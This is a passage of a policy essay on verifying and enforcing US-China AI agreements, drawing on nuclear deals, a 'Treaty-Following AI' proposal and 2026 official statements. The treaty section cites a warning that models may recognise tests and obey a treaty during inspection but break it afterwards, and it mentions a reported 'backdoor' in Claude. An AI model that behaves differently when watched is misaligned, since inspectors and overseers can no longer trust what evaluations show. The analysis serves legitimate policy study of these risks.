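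Rewards secured a valuable delay in North Korea's known plutonium programme, but not a full account of its earlier nuclear work. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze the programme in return for 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and a promise of two power reactors. International inspectors watched the freeze for eight years, during which those facilities produced no plutonium. But the deal postponed the full account until much of the reactor project was complete, and the reactors fell years behind schedule. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of having a secret uranium programme, the oil shipments stopped, and North Korea expelled the inspectors.

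In December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Libya disclosed its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and announced that it would give them up. It admitted inspectors and handed over equipment and weapon designs, and the United States lifted most of its trade sanctions in 2004. Libya had been under sanctions for years and had made little progress towards a bomb, so it gained more than it gave up. In 2011, NATO aircraft attacked Libyan forces during an uprising, and rebels killed Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea's government said Libya had made itself vulnerable by disarming.

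Neither case involved a country as powerful as China or the United States, but both suggest that a reward should arrive soon after each report. An AI agreement that gave China chips for pausing a project, but left its past training runs unexplained, would repeat the main weakness of the Agreed Framework. Libya's later history also makes it harder to persuade a rival that cooperation will bring lasting safety, although China would still be far better able to defend itself after declaring its chips than Libya was.

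### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

A newer proposal, *Treaty-Following AI*, would have states bind themselves through their AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. These agents would follow a government's instructions unless doing so would break a particular treaty. States would negotiate the treaty, then build this constraint into the agents they deploy. The agents would interpret the treaty under the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation or special rules in the agreement, which could also provide for arbitration.

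Under the example agreement, an agent managing a government data centre might refuse to start a large training run until the government had announced it. Another agent could compile the chip inventory and refuse to leave out a building. *Treaty-Following AI* also raises the possibility that such agents could make countries more likely to keep their promises to share the benefits of AI. For instance, an agent might release safety findings or computing time to the other country when a complete report arrived, without waiting for a new political decision.

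The proposal would treat an AI agent's actions as those of the state that deployed it, so a government could not blame its software for a breach. It would also discourage states from using AI to find loopholes. If AI systems come to do most of the work of training new models, agents that all refused to help would make it harder for a government to run a secret project.

The state could still use other agents or its own engineers. Before relying on the constraint, the other country would need evidence of which model was running and whether anyone had altered it, and that evidence would come from inside the state's own data centres. The scheme could therefore make an agreement easier to keep, but it could not compel a government that refused access. Dong also warns, in discussing verification more generally, that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. An agent that obeyed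 the treaty during an inspection might therefore break it afterwards. *Treaty-Following AI* accepts that the scheme depends on solving technical, legal and political problems.

### What Americans and Chinese said in 2026

Officials in both countries have spoken more about communication than enforcement. In September, Bessent said Washington wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). In November, he spoke of "balance and reciprocity" and expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). He also said the two governments should have no illusions about their differences.

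China's official statements were similarly general. In May, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two leading AI powers needed to work together (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). After the September talks, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. These statements do not specify what either country would do if the other failed to report an incident.

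The Chinese scholar Dong argues, contrary to the common view, that the United States and China can cooperate without building trust first. Dong points out that Cold War rivals used satellites and inspections because they did not trust each other. In Dong's account, Beijing doubts safety tests built around American companies' closed models because those companies have an interest in the result, and Washington is little reassured by a pledge that nobody outside China can check. Dong therefore proposes continuous, independent verification that both sides design together.

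Xiao Qian (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, recommends that the two governments first set up emergency contact points, then add incident reporting and a regular technical working group. Xiao, the deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, also warns that the two sides can reciprocate hostile moves as well as cooperation. U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of double standards. The United States has restricted some Chinese robots and power equipment, and Alibaba banned its staff from using Anthropic's Claude after a Chinese government database reported a "backdoor" in it.

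Xiao would prefer that the two governments avoid new sanctions shortly before a dialogue. That might protect the talks, but it would conflict with an agreement that automatically stopped chip deliveries after a missed report. A possible compromise is for the agreement to list its automatic penalties and exclude unrelated sanctions. Neither Dong nor Xiao proposes a penalty for a government that stops reporting.

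American advice on cooperating with China on AI is divided. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want a modest exchange of technical practices and no arms control negotiation. Dodge and Hochberg oppose arms control for AI altogether. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants the two countries to explore slowing frontier development together to give safety research more time. In July, leading figures from the major AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

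Even a government willing to comply may lack an agency to carry out the agreement. China has no agency with clear authority to evaluate frontier AI risks, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Until China decides who collects reports from its companies, the United States might mistake a bureaucratic delay for a refusal.

### What third countries can do

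Countries that host data centres can supply some of the missing information. They could require every operator on their territory to declare its chips and large training runs, whoever the customer was. If Beijing stopped reporting, Malaysia could still report on Chinese companies' computing there, and a European or Gulf state could do the same for American companies if Washington stopped. Hosts could also refuse permits or electricity to operators that did not comply. Host-country reporting would not cover data centres inside the United States or China, and companies could move sensitive work home.

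Countries that supply chip inputs can make a stronger threat, but they also have more reason not to carry it out. Halting shipments could hurt the United States as well as China, since Nvidia depends on Taiwanese and South Korean companies. But Taiwan relies on American weapons, South Korea hosts American troops, and the Dutch company ASML gets the light sources for its most advanced machines from a subsidiary in San Diego. None of these governments is likely to halt shipments because Washington withheld a report. Some also want to develop AI themselves. Lee supports an international body to verify dangerous uses of AI, but wants South Korea to speed up its own development in the meantime.

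An offer by third countries to monitor an AI agreement would not produce one if either the United States or China did not want it. In August 1986 six governments, including India, Mexico and Sweden, offered to help verify a halt to American and Soviet nuclear tests. The Soviet Union had already paused its tests, but the United States continued its own, so the offer could not produce a joint halt.

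If both governments were willing, a neutral country could make the exchange safer by hosting an office that held each government's encrypted declaration and released the two only after both had arrived. Neither government would have to reveal its data first, and one that filed nothing would receive nothing. The office could not tell whether either declaration was true, so the two governments would still have to check each other's reports themselves.
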